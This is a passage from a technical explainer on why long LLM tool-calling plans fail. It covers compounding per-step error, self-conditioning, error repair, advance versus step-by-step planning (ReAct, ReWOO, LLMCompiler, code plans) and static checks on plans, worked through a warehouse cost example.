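| 0.99 | 93% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Pessimists conclude that long plans are hopeless, since even a model that gets 99% of steps right fails most plans of 100 steps. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

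In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to argue that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of plans a model can complete. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the half-success length by about ten. When *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. Plan length could therefore keep doubling at a steady pace while scores on short tests barely changed.

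A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses. For a plan to succeed 95% of the time, it can have only about 5 steps if each step is 99% accurate, or 51 if each is 99.9% accurate.

### What the formula assumes

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that *p*ⁿ is exact only if steps fail independently, they fail at a fixed rate, and the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. The last condition combines three assumptions, so there are five in total.

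| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is needed | The answer doesn't use some steps | Too low |
| The error rate is constant | Later steps go wrong more often | Too high, if *p* comes from short plans |
| Errors are independent | Errors cluster in certain runs | Too low |
| No error is repaired | The model notices an error and corrects it | Too low |
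| Every error reaches the answer | A later step masks the error | Too low |

Most of these failures make the formula too pessimistic. But a rising error rate makes it too optimistic, and in a long plan this effect could outweigh the others.

### Number of steps and dependency depth

The *n* in the formula should count only the steps that the answer depends on. In the warehouse plan, the answer depends on all seven. Adding an eighth step whose result is never used would leave the estimate at 70%.

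A recorded run can also be longer than the task requires. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. Using 80 as *n* would count the extra operations caused by errors as part of the task.

The formula *p*ⁿ does not account for dependency depth. Suppose one plan looks up 100 unrelated prices, while another has 100 steps that each use the previous result. If each step is right 99% of the time and no errors are masked or repaired, both plans have a 37% chance of being entirely correct. But the first plan gets 99 results right on average and the second only about 63, because an error in a chain makes every later result wrong. Depth therefore matters a lot if a partly correct result is useful. It also matters if deeper steps are harder to get right, as GPT-5's results on FuncBenchGen suggested.

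### Errors that cluster

For a given average error rate, a plan is more likely to run without errors if its errors tend to occur together. Suppose a plan has two steps that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed 81% of the time. If the steps always fail together, both succeed 90% of the time, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

When errors cluster, the number of errors varies more between runs, and more variation around the same average can mean more runs with no errors. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes instead that this variation must make success fall faster than *p*ⁿ. For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time and always fail together, the paper's formula gives a success rate of at most 75%, but the true rate is 90%.

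Errors can cluster just because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half, for an average of 95%. For plans of 20 steps, raising that average to the 20th power predicts 36% success. The true figure is 56%, because the model always succeeds on the easy half and succeeds 12% of the time on the hard half.

### A direct test of the formula

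*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula's predictions with real results. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on small jobs such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a value. The models did each job separately and also did chains of up to 20 jobs. Multiplying the success rates of the separate jobs gives the predicted success rate for each chain.

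For chains of two, the average predicted and actual success rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time. The calculation used separate success rates for each model and each simulated environment, so differences between models can't explain the gap.

Much of the gap probably comes from the grading. The scoring program checked only the last job and the earlier jobs it depended on, which were few. Successful runs of 20 jobs typically needed just 14 calls, so the models must have skipped some jobs, and the real *n* was well below 20. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that can handle the early jobs in an environment can usually handle the later ones, which would be a form of clustering.

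The 74.4% leaves out two groups of chains containing many that no model ever completed. Including them lowers the figure to 60.9%.

In 77% of the failed 20-job runs, the model had done all the required work but gave a final answer that the scoring program rejected, so these failures had little to do with accumulating errors. Nearly all of them came from two of the nine environments.

### Do models get worse after their own mistakes?

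Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's error rate stays constant when it has everything it needs. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

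The models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 versions with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would take 69 turns to reach that point.

The researchers counted an update as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors can't explain the fall in accuracy. The models were also nearly perfect at looking up numbers and adding two numbers as separate tasks, so the difficulty came from combining these operations while keeping a running total.

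Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, which could have been because the history was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen error rate and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a likely continuation.

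Larger models were more accurate over many turns, but they were no better at handling errors planted in the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as its error rate rose.

### Models that reason before answering

The effect of earlier errors disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement training may lead a model to favor the right answer over a likely continuation. They also suggest a second possible reason, which is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns and so made each turn more independent of the ones before it.

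The reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers. Presumably the models recalculated the total from the original words, which were all still in the conversation. This may not be possible in a plan made of tool calls. A model can't recalculate a wrong order count without calling the database again, so it's unclear how far the result applies to such plans.

Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still became less accurate as planted errors increased, although the planted histories included artificial reasoning, which makes this test harder to interpret. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, because the model needed only the last total from its earlier answers. Hiding older results made performance worse in Mehrotra and colleagues' sum task, where later steps needed them.

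Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

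But these long lists are not necessarily deep plans. A model could add 2,000 numbers in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish after 11 rounds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their single-turn test easier in principle than one where each step depends on the one before. The turn-by-turn version doesn't have this weakness because the words arrive one at a time.

### Later tests of a rising error rate

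A follow-up on Qwen3-8B suggests that the error rate rises for only some kinds of work. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the model process 400 records without reasoning first. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and indicate whether the record's code had appeared before.

The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and addition errors did not clearly rise. Errors in recognising codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second, partly because the later steps were harder. Some codes in the second half had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which was impossible near the start. When a code had appeared only 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it about as often in both halves. But the model also became much more likely to mistake a new code for one it had already seen.

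Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to the counter partway through. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. The model kept adding one correctly, so this is ordinary error propagation rather than self-conditioning. When each new message stated the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

Serval notes that the share of runs without an error falls steadily whether the error rate is constant or rising, so a falling curve is not enough to show that a model is getting worse. The shape of the curve can help tell the two apart. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on its repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then dropped to zero faster than any constant error rate would predict.

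The newest models also do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell much less when the model worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. These tasks differ considerably from looking up records and passing the results on, and the scores don't show whether the error rate per stage rises.

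### How often one error follows another

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how often one error follows another when models track a changing state without tools. In their main task, a model had to put a list into a given order by swapping neighbouring items, writing out the list after each swap. The model made an error in 8.9% of steps after an error and 3.1% of steps after a correct step.

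Guo and colleagues found how many swaps a problem could require before a model failed half the time. The twelve models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, reached that point at between 19 and 31 swaps. GPT-4o's results fit an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each swap, which puts the point at 22 swaps. A constant 2% error rate would put it at 34. Guo and colleagues inferred these rates from the final results and did not measure them at each swap.

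None of this applies directly to plans made of tool calls. When the models could call a program that solved the whole puzzle, they succeeded on 76% to 94% of the problems requiring more than 20 swaps, compared with 17% to 42% without it. In the warehouse plan, the executor stores every result, so the model doesn't have to track a changing state. The earlier figures are more relevant when a model has to copy and remember values itself.

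Agents that do use tools show an even larger difference. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined runs in which people had labelled every step as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

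These differences don't prove that one error causes the next. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, no step affects any other, yet the error rate is 10% after an error and 4.7% after a correct step, because errors happen only on the hard tasks. Differences in difficulty probably contribute to the gap between 3.0% and 40.4%, but they are unlikely to explain one that large on their own. Many of the later errors are also inherited from earlier ones. Two language models classified the errors, and the share they labeled as fresh fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

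Comparing runs of the same model on the same task controls for task difficulty. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. A call counted as unusual if fewer than half of the successful runs of the task used that tool. After one unusual call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. But an unusual call isn't necessarily a mistake, and a valid alternative route might need several in a row.

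Even if one error makes the next more likely, this doesn't reduce the chance of an error-free run. That chance is the product of the model's accuracy at each step when all earlier steps were correct, whether or not errors are independent. After the first error, this effect, called self-conditioning, adds more errors and makes recovery less likely.

### What repair does to the estimate

Models repair some of their errors, but the rate varies widely. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps on two tests of tool use, as judged by a language model. Rahman and colleagues counted an agent as having recovered if it solved the task after making a mistake. Agents recovered in 72% of the runs with mistakes in software engineering and 19% in computer use. They attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test shows that something is wrong even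 if the agent hasn't noticed.

Checking each step can also introduce errors. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy per step after a check:

new accuracy = *p* × (1 − *f* × *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*

Here *c* is the share of errors that the check catches, and *r* is the share of caught errors that the model fixes. The share of correct steps that the check wrongly flags is *f*, and *b* is the share of those flagged steps that the model makes wrong.

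Suppose a check catches half of all errors and the model fixes 80% of those, but the check also flags 5% of correct steps and the model spoils a fifth of those. If the model gets 95% of steps right without the check, the check raises that to about 96%, and the plan length at which half of plans succeed rises from 14 steps to 17. If the model gets 99% of steps right, the same check lowers that to 98.4% and cuts the length from 69 steps to 43, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct steps to spoil.

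A reliable way to repair errors could make long plans much more likely to succeed. In a hypothetical calculation by Wang and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance at each step of permanently ruining the run. Without repair, about 5% of runs are free of errors after 100 steps, as *p*ⁿ predicts. If each error also has a 25% chance of being repaired at every step, about 60% are. To achieve that without repair, the model would have to cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.5% per step.

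## Plans written in advance and plans made step by step

If `order_count(South)` wrongly returns 0, a model that receives this result before choosing its next call can retry the count or ask the manager about it. A model that wrote all seven calls beforehand can't do either, so the run stops at the division by zero.

In an advance plan, the model writes every call before it sees any result. In a step-by-step plan, it chooses each call after seeing the earlier results. Many systems fall somewhere in between.

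### Four ways to answer the warehouse question

ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known step-by-step method. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, makes a call, reads the result and repeats until it can answer. With one call per turn, the warehouse question takes eight turns, seven for the calls and one for the answer.

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", runs the language model only twice. In the first run, the model acts as a planner and writes the whole plan, with references in place of the results. Workers then carry out the tool calls. In the second run, the model acts as a solver, using the question, the plan and all the results to write the answer. Xu and colleagues found that ReWOO did better when they told the solver to use this material with caution, perhaps because the solver could then compensate for some bad plans and results.

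LLMCompiler also plans in advance, but it starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready, so the four database calls in the warehouse plan can run together. The first calls can start while the planner is still writing the later ones. If the right next step depends on the results of earlier calls, LLMCompiler can send those results back to the planner, which writes a new set of calls. Kim and colleagues note that a simple either-or choice doesn't need a new plan, because the planner can write both branches in advance.

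The model can also write the plan as a program, in which variables carry results from one call to the next:

```python
cost = {}
for w in ["North", "South"]:
    orders = order_count(w)
    if orders == 0:
        raise ValueError(w + " has no orders")
    cost[w] = total_cost(w) / orders
print(min(cost, key=cost.get), abs(cost["North"] - cost["South"]))
```

The program prints `North 2.0`, so the model doesn't have to work out which warehouse a positive or negative gap refers to. The loop also makes it impossible to divide South's costs by North's orders, as `divide($4,$2)` did. The program checks for a count of zero, but it would still accept a count of 1,000 in place of 10,000.

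### Errors that each form invites and can correct

| Form | Errors it invites | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step (ReAct) | Miscopied values, repeated calls, stopping too early, losing sight of the question | Any error that shows in a result |
| Fixed plan (ReWOO) | Wrong guesses about what a tool will return | Only what the solver can put right at the end |
| Graph with replanning (LLMCompiler) | Wrong guesses about results, until the next replanning | Errors that show in the results sent back to the planner |
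| Program | Wrong guesses about the format of a result; strange results that the model never sees | Problems the program tests for, and crashes if the model can try again |

None of the four reliably corrects a silent error. A step-by-step model has the best chance because it receives every result, but it still has to detect the error.

A model that plans step by step rereads its own mistakes at every turn. Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors can make further errors more likely, at least in models that don't reason before each answer. When the plan is written in advance, a bad result can't change which calls come next, so the calls at least still address the original question.

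### ReWOO and ReAct in 2023

In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct using gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. ReWOO was more accurate on all six public question sets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ReWOO scored 42.4% and ReAct 40.8%. The paper gives the average gain as 4.4% in absolute terms, but the accuracies it lists imply 2.6 percentage points, so 4.4% is probably a relative gain.

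The reduction in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, was much larger: ReWOO used 64% fewer. A step-by-step model receives its instructions and the whole history again at every turn. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each step adds 100, the model reads 10,800 tokens for a plan of seven calls when it works step by step, but only 2,700 with ReWOO. With 20 calls, the figures are 42,000 and 4,000.

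Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. They conclude that ReWOO is relatively robust to failing tools. But both methods did much worse than the same model answering directly without tools, which scored 37.8%. ReWOO's correct answers must have come from the model's own knowledge, and in many real tasks it would be better to report the failure than to answer that way.

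To find out why the fixed plan did better under normal conditions, the researchers labelled 100 failed HotpotQA runs for each method. A run could have more than one label.

| Cause of failure | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning went astray | 76 | 51 |
| Search found nothing useful | 20 | 29 |
| Ran out of room for text | 18 | 0 |
| Right evidence, wrong answer | 3 | 11 |
| Ambiguous or outdated question | 17 | 17 |

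ReAct often got stuck after a bad result. It would try one tool, then another, then return to the first, until it reached the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. After more than four steps, it sometimes drifted from the original question. Kim and colleagues likewise found that ReAct repeated calls or stopped early on partial results, and reported that LLMCompiler was up to 9% more accurate.

ReWOO's failures came more from wrong assumptions about what the tools would return. For example, it planned to look up a person on Wikipedia and extract their age from the result, but the result didn't always contain an age. When the age was missing, a step-by-step model could have searched again.

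These results are now mainly of historical interest. Current models can process far more text and are much less likely to repeat the same steps, so they would probably lose less by working step by step. Wrong expectations are harder to avoid when planning in advance, since even a very capable planner can't predict with certainty what a search will return.

### What drives ReAct's results

ReAct's success could come from the reasoning between calls, from seeing the results, or from the worked examples in its prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tests these explanations on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. ReAct's original prompt contains two solved examples of the same kind of task as the one the model must solve, with reasoning between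 the actions.

In one variation, the researchers moved all of an example's reasoning to the beginning. In another, they replaced it with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Original ReAct | Reasoning all at the start | Stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% |
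| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus (2024 version) | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% |

The three OpenAI models did better when the reasoning came at the start, and the stock phrase reduced their success little or not at all. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the reasoning matters much. That conclusion doesn't fit Claude Opus, which did best of the four models with the original prompt but whose success fell by almost half with the stock phrase.

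Success did depend on how closely the examples resembled the task. It dropped sharply when the examples showed a different household task, even though the tasks share most of their actions. It also fell when the researchers replaced names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet".

The agents saw the result of every action in all of these variations. The study therefore casts doubt on the value of reasoning between calls but doesn't show that a model could do without the results. It also probably applies less to current models, which usually call tools without needing solved examples of the same task.

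### Plans written as code

Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, released in November 2025, has the model write a Python program, which runs in an isolated environment and pauses whenever it calls a tool. The program receives the tool's result, and the model receives only what the program prints. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. Calling the tools directly would add more than 2,000 expense items to the model's context, whereas the program adds up the expenses and prints two or three names.

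Measured gains in accuracy range from none to large. At launch, Anthropic reported an increase from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of finding internal information. The gains were larger in web search, where a program can discard irrelevant text before the model reads it. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that such filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 45.3% to 61.6%.

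But Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the feature's current documentation, reports no change in accuracy on a project-management test with 75 tools, although the model read 38% less text. Scores were also unchanged on τ²-bench, a customer-service test with one or two calls per turn, and the cost rose by about 8%. The web-search gains therefore seem to come mostly from giving the model less irrelevant text to read, and may not mean that it passes values between calls more reliably.

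Programs introduce a new difficulty, because the model has to write code that handles a result before seeing it. If `order_count` returns a record with several fields instead of a plain number, the division in the program above fails. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, measured how much this matters on 119 invented office tasks, using three open-weight models with reasoning turned off. Each model could run up to three programs per task. In one version, the tool descriptions explained each tool's output, such as whether it was a list and what its fields were called. The other version left this out.

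| Model | Separate calls | Program, returns described | Program, returns not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Without descriptions of what the tools return, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse when writing programs than when making separate calls. A model that makes separate calls can look at a result before using it, so it needs the description less. Schemas often leave out what tools return, so anyone who lets a model write programs should document this clearly.

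The first two columns also differ in tool access, since models making separate calls were given all 42 tools while those writing programs searched for the ones they needed. Rai also tested a version in which a small model chose the tools beforehand for both methods. Writing programs still raised the success rate, from 82.4% to 98.3% for Qwen, from 86.6% to 93.3% for Gemma and from 56.3% to 67.2% for Nemotron. The tasks came from only 21 templates, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

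*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with ordinary tool calls on 14 models and 309 tasks from BFCL. Eleven models did at least as well with programs, but the average score was slightly lower with programs (77.0%) than with ordinary calls (78.6%). The other three, all OpenAI models and including GPT-4o, lost 20 to 27 percentage points because they wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a line break, which made the programs crash.

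This comparison provides little evidence about passing results between steps, because the tools only returned the arguments they received. One task was to find the circumference of a circle and then the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. The circumference tool didn't return the circumference, so the model had to calculate it in its program.

The results are more informative about large numbers of independent calls. With ordinary calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call on tasks with up to 70 lookups, but never made all of them on tasks with 100. With a program, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 either way.

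### Do agents follow the plans they declare?

A common compromise is to have the model write a plan and then work step by step with the plan in its prompt, but nothing forces the model to follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (September 2026) checked how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B followed their plans. The tasks came from ALFWorld; from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software; and from Mind2Web and WebArena, where they use websites.

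A program with rules for each benchmark matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as followed only if it could match every step in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans followed | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
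| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Longer plans would do worse on this measure even if agents skipped steps at a constant rate. On Mind2Web, the models followed an average of 32% of plans with four or five steps. At a constant skipping rate, they would follow 32% × 32%, or about 10%, of plans twice as long, which is what the study found. On ALFWorld, the same calculation gives 17%, but the models followed fewer than 1%, so the agents did seem to lose track of longer plans there.

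The percentages are rough because it's hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. Two people who independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs had an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the program's judgments and theirs was similar, with scores of 0.31 and 0.34.

Departing from a plan can also be right. If the spray bottle is already on the toilet, the model doesn't need to search the cabinets for it. Still, the plans added little. Having a plan in the prompt raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six, compared with working step by step without one.

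Success rates were often much higher when software controlled the order of the steps. DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48.0% with a plan in the prompt to 91.8% with the best of four systems that did this. That system carried out several plans and kept the most promising result, so some of the improvement probably came from extra attempts. Another system, which split the task into subgoals and assigned them to separate workers, reached 84.0%.

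### Which questions suit which form

The best choice between writing a plan in advance and making it step by step depends mainly on how much of the plan the model can work out from the question alone. Four questions about the warehouses illustrate this.

| Question | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the two had the lower cost per order? | Fixed plan | The question determines every call |
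| Which of our 60 warehouses had the lowest? | Program | The same calls repeat, and the model needs only one of the results |
| Which was cheaper, and what were the other's five biggest costs? | Graph with replanning, or a program | One result determines a later call in a predictable way |
| Why did South's costs rise in October? | Step by step | Each finding suggests what to look at next |

Anthropic similarly recommends programs for checking many items or filtering large results, and advises against them when the model has to think about each result before the next call or when a user has to respond between calls.

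A fixed plan is least suitable when the model doesn't know its surroundings. Xu and colleagues give the example of an ALFWorld task in which the agent must put a vase in a safe, and the vase might be in any of more than 20 places in the room. A plan written in advance would have to include searching all of them, whereas a step-by-step agent can stop when it finds the vase.

Oota and colleagues' results partly support this. Two of their four systems differed mainly in whether the agent could revise its plan after each step. Each cell shows the success rate with a fixed plan, then with a revisable one.

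| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.6%, 63.3% | 55.0%, 66.2% | 51.5%, 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.2%, 39.5% | 30.3%, 23.9% | 24.7%, 17.0% |
| Mind2Web | 4.8%, 5.3% | 3.6%, 3.2% | 14.7%, 11.4% |
| WebArena | 37.2%, 38.9% | 36.4%, 31.5% | 29.0%, 36.4% |

Revising the plan helped all three models only on ALFWorld, where the agent has to search for objects. On the other benchmarks, it helped DeepSeek slightly but made Qwen perform worse on each of them, so revision is evidently useful only if the model reacts well to results.

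The models in this study chose poorly when allowed to pick the form of plan for each task. In 11 of the 12 combinations, using the single best system for every task worked better than letting the model pick one of the four. On WebArena, for example, DeepSeek completed 46.0% of tasks when it chose the system and 58.0% when it always used the one that tries several plans.

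## Checking a plan before it runs

A static check tests a plan without running any of its tools, so it can stop a faulty plan before it changes a record or spends money. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a check needs the complete plan. If a model chooses its calls one at a time, software can check only the next one. *StateMirror* (2026) checks the next call for coding agents by testing whether the conditions the call depends on are true at that moment.

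### Six checks in order

Later checks rely on earlier ones, so the order matters. For example, software can't compare an argument with a tool's schema if the tool doesn't exist.

| Check | Warehouse call that fails it |
|---|---|
| The plan parses | `divide($1,$2`, with no closing bracket |
| The tools exist | `cost_per_order(North)` |
| The arguments fit the schema | `divide($1)`, with one number missing |
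| References point backwards | `subtract($8,$3)` |
| Types agree between steps | `lowest($3)`, where the tool needs a list |
| Preconditions hold | `divide($4,$5)`, if `$5` could be 0 |

Checking tools and arguments requires only the schemas. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) uses three rules: the function must exist, the call must use the defined argument names and include every required argument, and each value must have the right type.

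These rules miss an omitted argument if the schema makes it optional. In *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026), a sorting tool had an optional argument for the direction. A plan meant to sort from highest to lowest could leave it out, and the tool would sort the wrong way without reporting an error. Harikumar made the argument required, so the checker rejects any plan without it.

### SPIN: checking the form of a plan

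Ozaki and Patel (2026), in *SPIN*, built a checker for plans about industrial equipment such as chillers. Each step in a plan has four lines that state the task, the agent assigned to it, the earlier steps it depends on and the expected output. The checker requires that every step has all four lines, the steps are numbered without gaps, every agent is on a fixed list, and steps depend only on earlier ones. If a plan fails, the model receives a list of the errors and writes a new plan.

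The checker rejected all six faulty plans that Ozaki and Patel wrote to test it. One was a two-step plan that depended on a step 3, and the checker reported both that step 3 didn't exist and that it wasn't an earlier step. It would reject `subtract($8,$3)` for the same reasons.

The table shows how many of 141 plans from each model passed, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the checker's help.

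| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Granite 4 Small | 94.3% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.5% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1% | 17.0% |

These pass rates are a poor measure of how well the models plan, because the most common errors were missing or extra lines, unknown agent names and gaps in the numbering. Even with the checker's help, 72% of gpt-oss-120b's plans had unequal numbers of the four kinds of line. The results do show that models sometimes fail to correct a plan even when given an accurate error message.

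The full SPIN system raised the share of tasks accomplished from 63.8% to 70.6%. But it also stops a plan early when a language model judges that the steps so far are enough to answer the question, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the checker.

### Types and trial runs

A type check compares what one step returns with what the next step accepts. PlanCompiler uses types such as file path, table and database connection, and rejects a plan if any two connected steps don't match. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives the example of a step that reads the fields `passages` and `summary` from an earlier result that contains neither. Both steps handle structured records, so checking only the general type would miss the error.

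AgenticData, a data-analysis system (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), finds errors in a plan before it runs by doing a trial run that uses only the tables' column names, without reading any data. Suppose a plan loads a table with the columns `warehouse`, `cost` and `order_id`, keeps only `warehouse` and `cost`, and then counts the values in `order_id`. The checker rejects this plan because the second step removes the column that the third step needs.

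AgenticData also uses existing software to check code inside a plan. For example, it uses PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command, which shows how the database would carry out a query, to find some errors without running the query.

Language models then check whether the plan answers the question. One looks for logical gaps, such as a plan for finding the top ten items that never sorts them. Another reconstructs the question from the sub-problems and compares it with the original. In principle, this could catch the warehouse plan that uses `item_count`, because the reconstructed question would be about the cost per item. Unlike the trial run, these checks depend on a model's judgement.

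### Preconditions

A precondition is something that must be true before a call can work. For instance, a tool that cancels orders might require that the order exists and hasn't shipped. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces the idea to STRIPS, a classical way of describing actions by their preconditions and effects. To check a plan, software applies each step's effects in turn and tests whether the next step's preconditions hold.

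*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) suggests that plans are worth checking before they run. The four models it tested failed to reach the goal in most of the planning problems, which needed 2 to 30 actions. Their most frequent mistake was ignoring preconditions, and no prompting strategy reliably prevented it. The paper recommends software that blocks actions whose preconditions are not met.

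When an advance plan is checked, the results that the preconditions apply to don't exist yet. *Soteria* (2026) therefore checks the preconditions against what each tool's description guarantees about its result. Suppose `order_count` guarantees only a whole number of zero or more, and `divide` requires its second number to be nonzero. A checker this strict would reject even the correct warehouse plan, because `$2` or `$5` might be zero. The model would have to add a branch for that case, like the test in the Python version of the plan, but division by zero would then be impossible.

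Ordinary tool schemas mostly leave out preconditions and effects, so someone has to write them down. Contract2Tool studies whether software can learn them from evidence of how tools behave. A checker that relied on learned preconditions would inherit any mistakes in them.

### Three faulty versions of the warehouse plan

Each of the first two versions below has a wrong reference in its last step. The third version of the plan is correct, but the database will return 10,500 for South's orders instead of 10,000.

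| Check | `subtract($8,$3)` | `subtract($5,$3)` | Wrong order count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, tools and schema | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| References point backwards | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Types, with plain numbers | – | Passes | Passes |
| Types, with units | – | Fails | Passes |

The unit check has to work out the unit of each result. For example, dividing money by orders gives money per order. `subtract` requires two numbers with the same unit, so the plan fails the check at `subtract($5,$3)`, where one number is a count of orders and the other is money per order.

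Checking the dependency graph catches the mistake in `divide($4,$2)`, which checking units misses. Because the call uses North's order count instead of South's, no arrows lead into or out of `$5`. PlanCompiler's rule against unconnected steps would catch this. It wouldn't catch `subtract($5,$3)`, which leaves `$6` unused, because arrows still lead into `$6`. A stricter rule requiring every result except the last to be used by a later step would catch both mistakes, even without units. It would also reject plans with a harmless extra step, so it might work better as a warning.

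No static check can catch the wrong order count, because the number doesn't exist until the database returns it. Before the plan runs, the checker can only use the fact that `order_count` returns a whole number, and 10,500 is a whole number. Catching the error requires checking the actual result.

### Checks that a model writes

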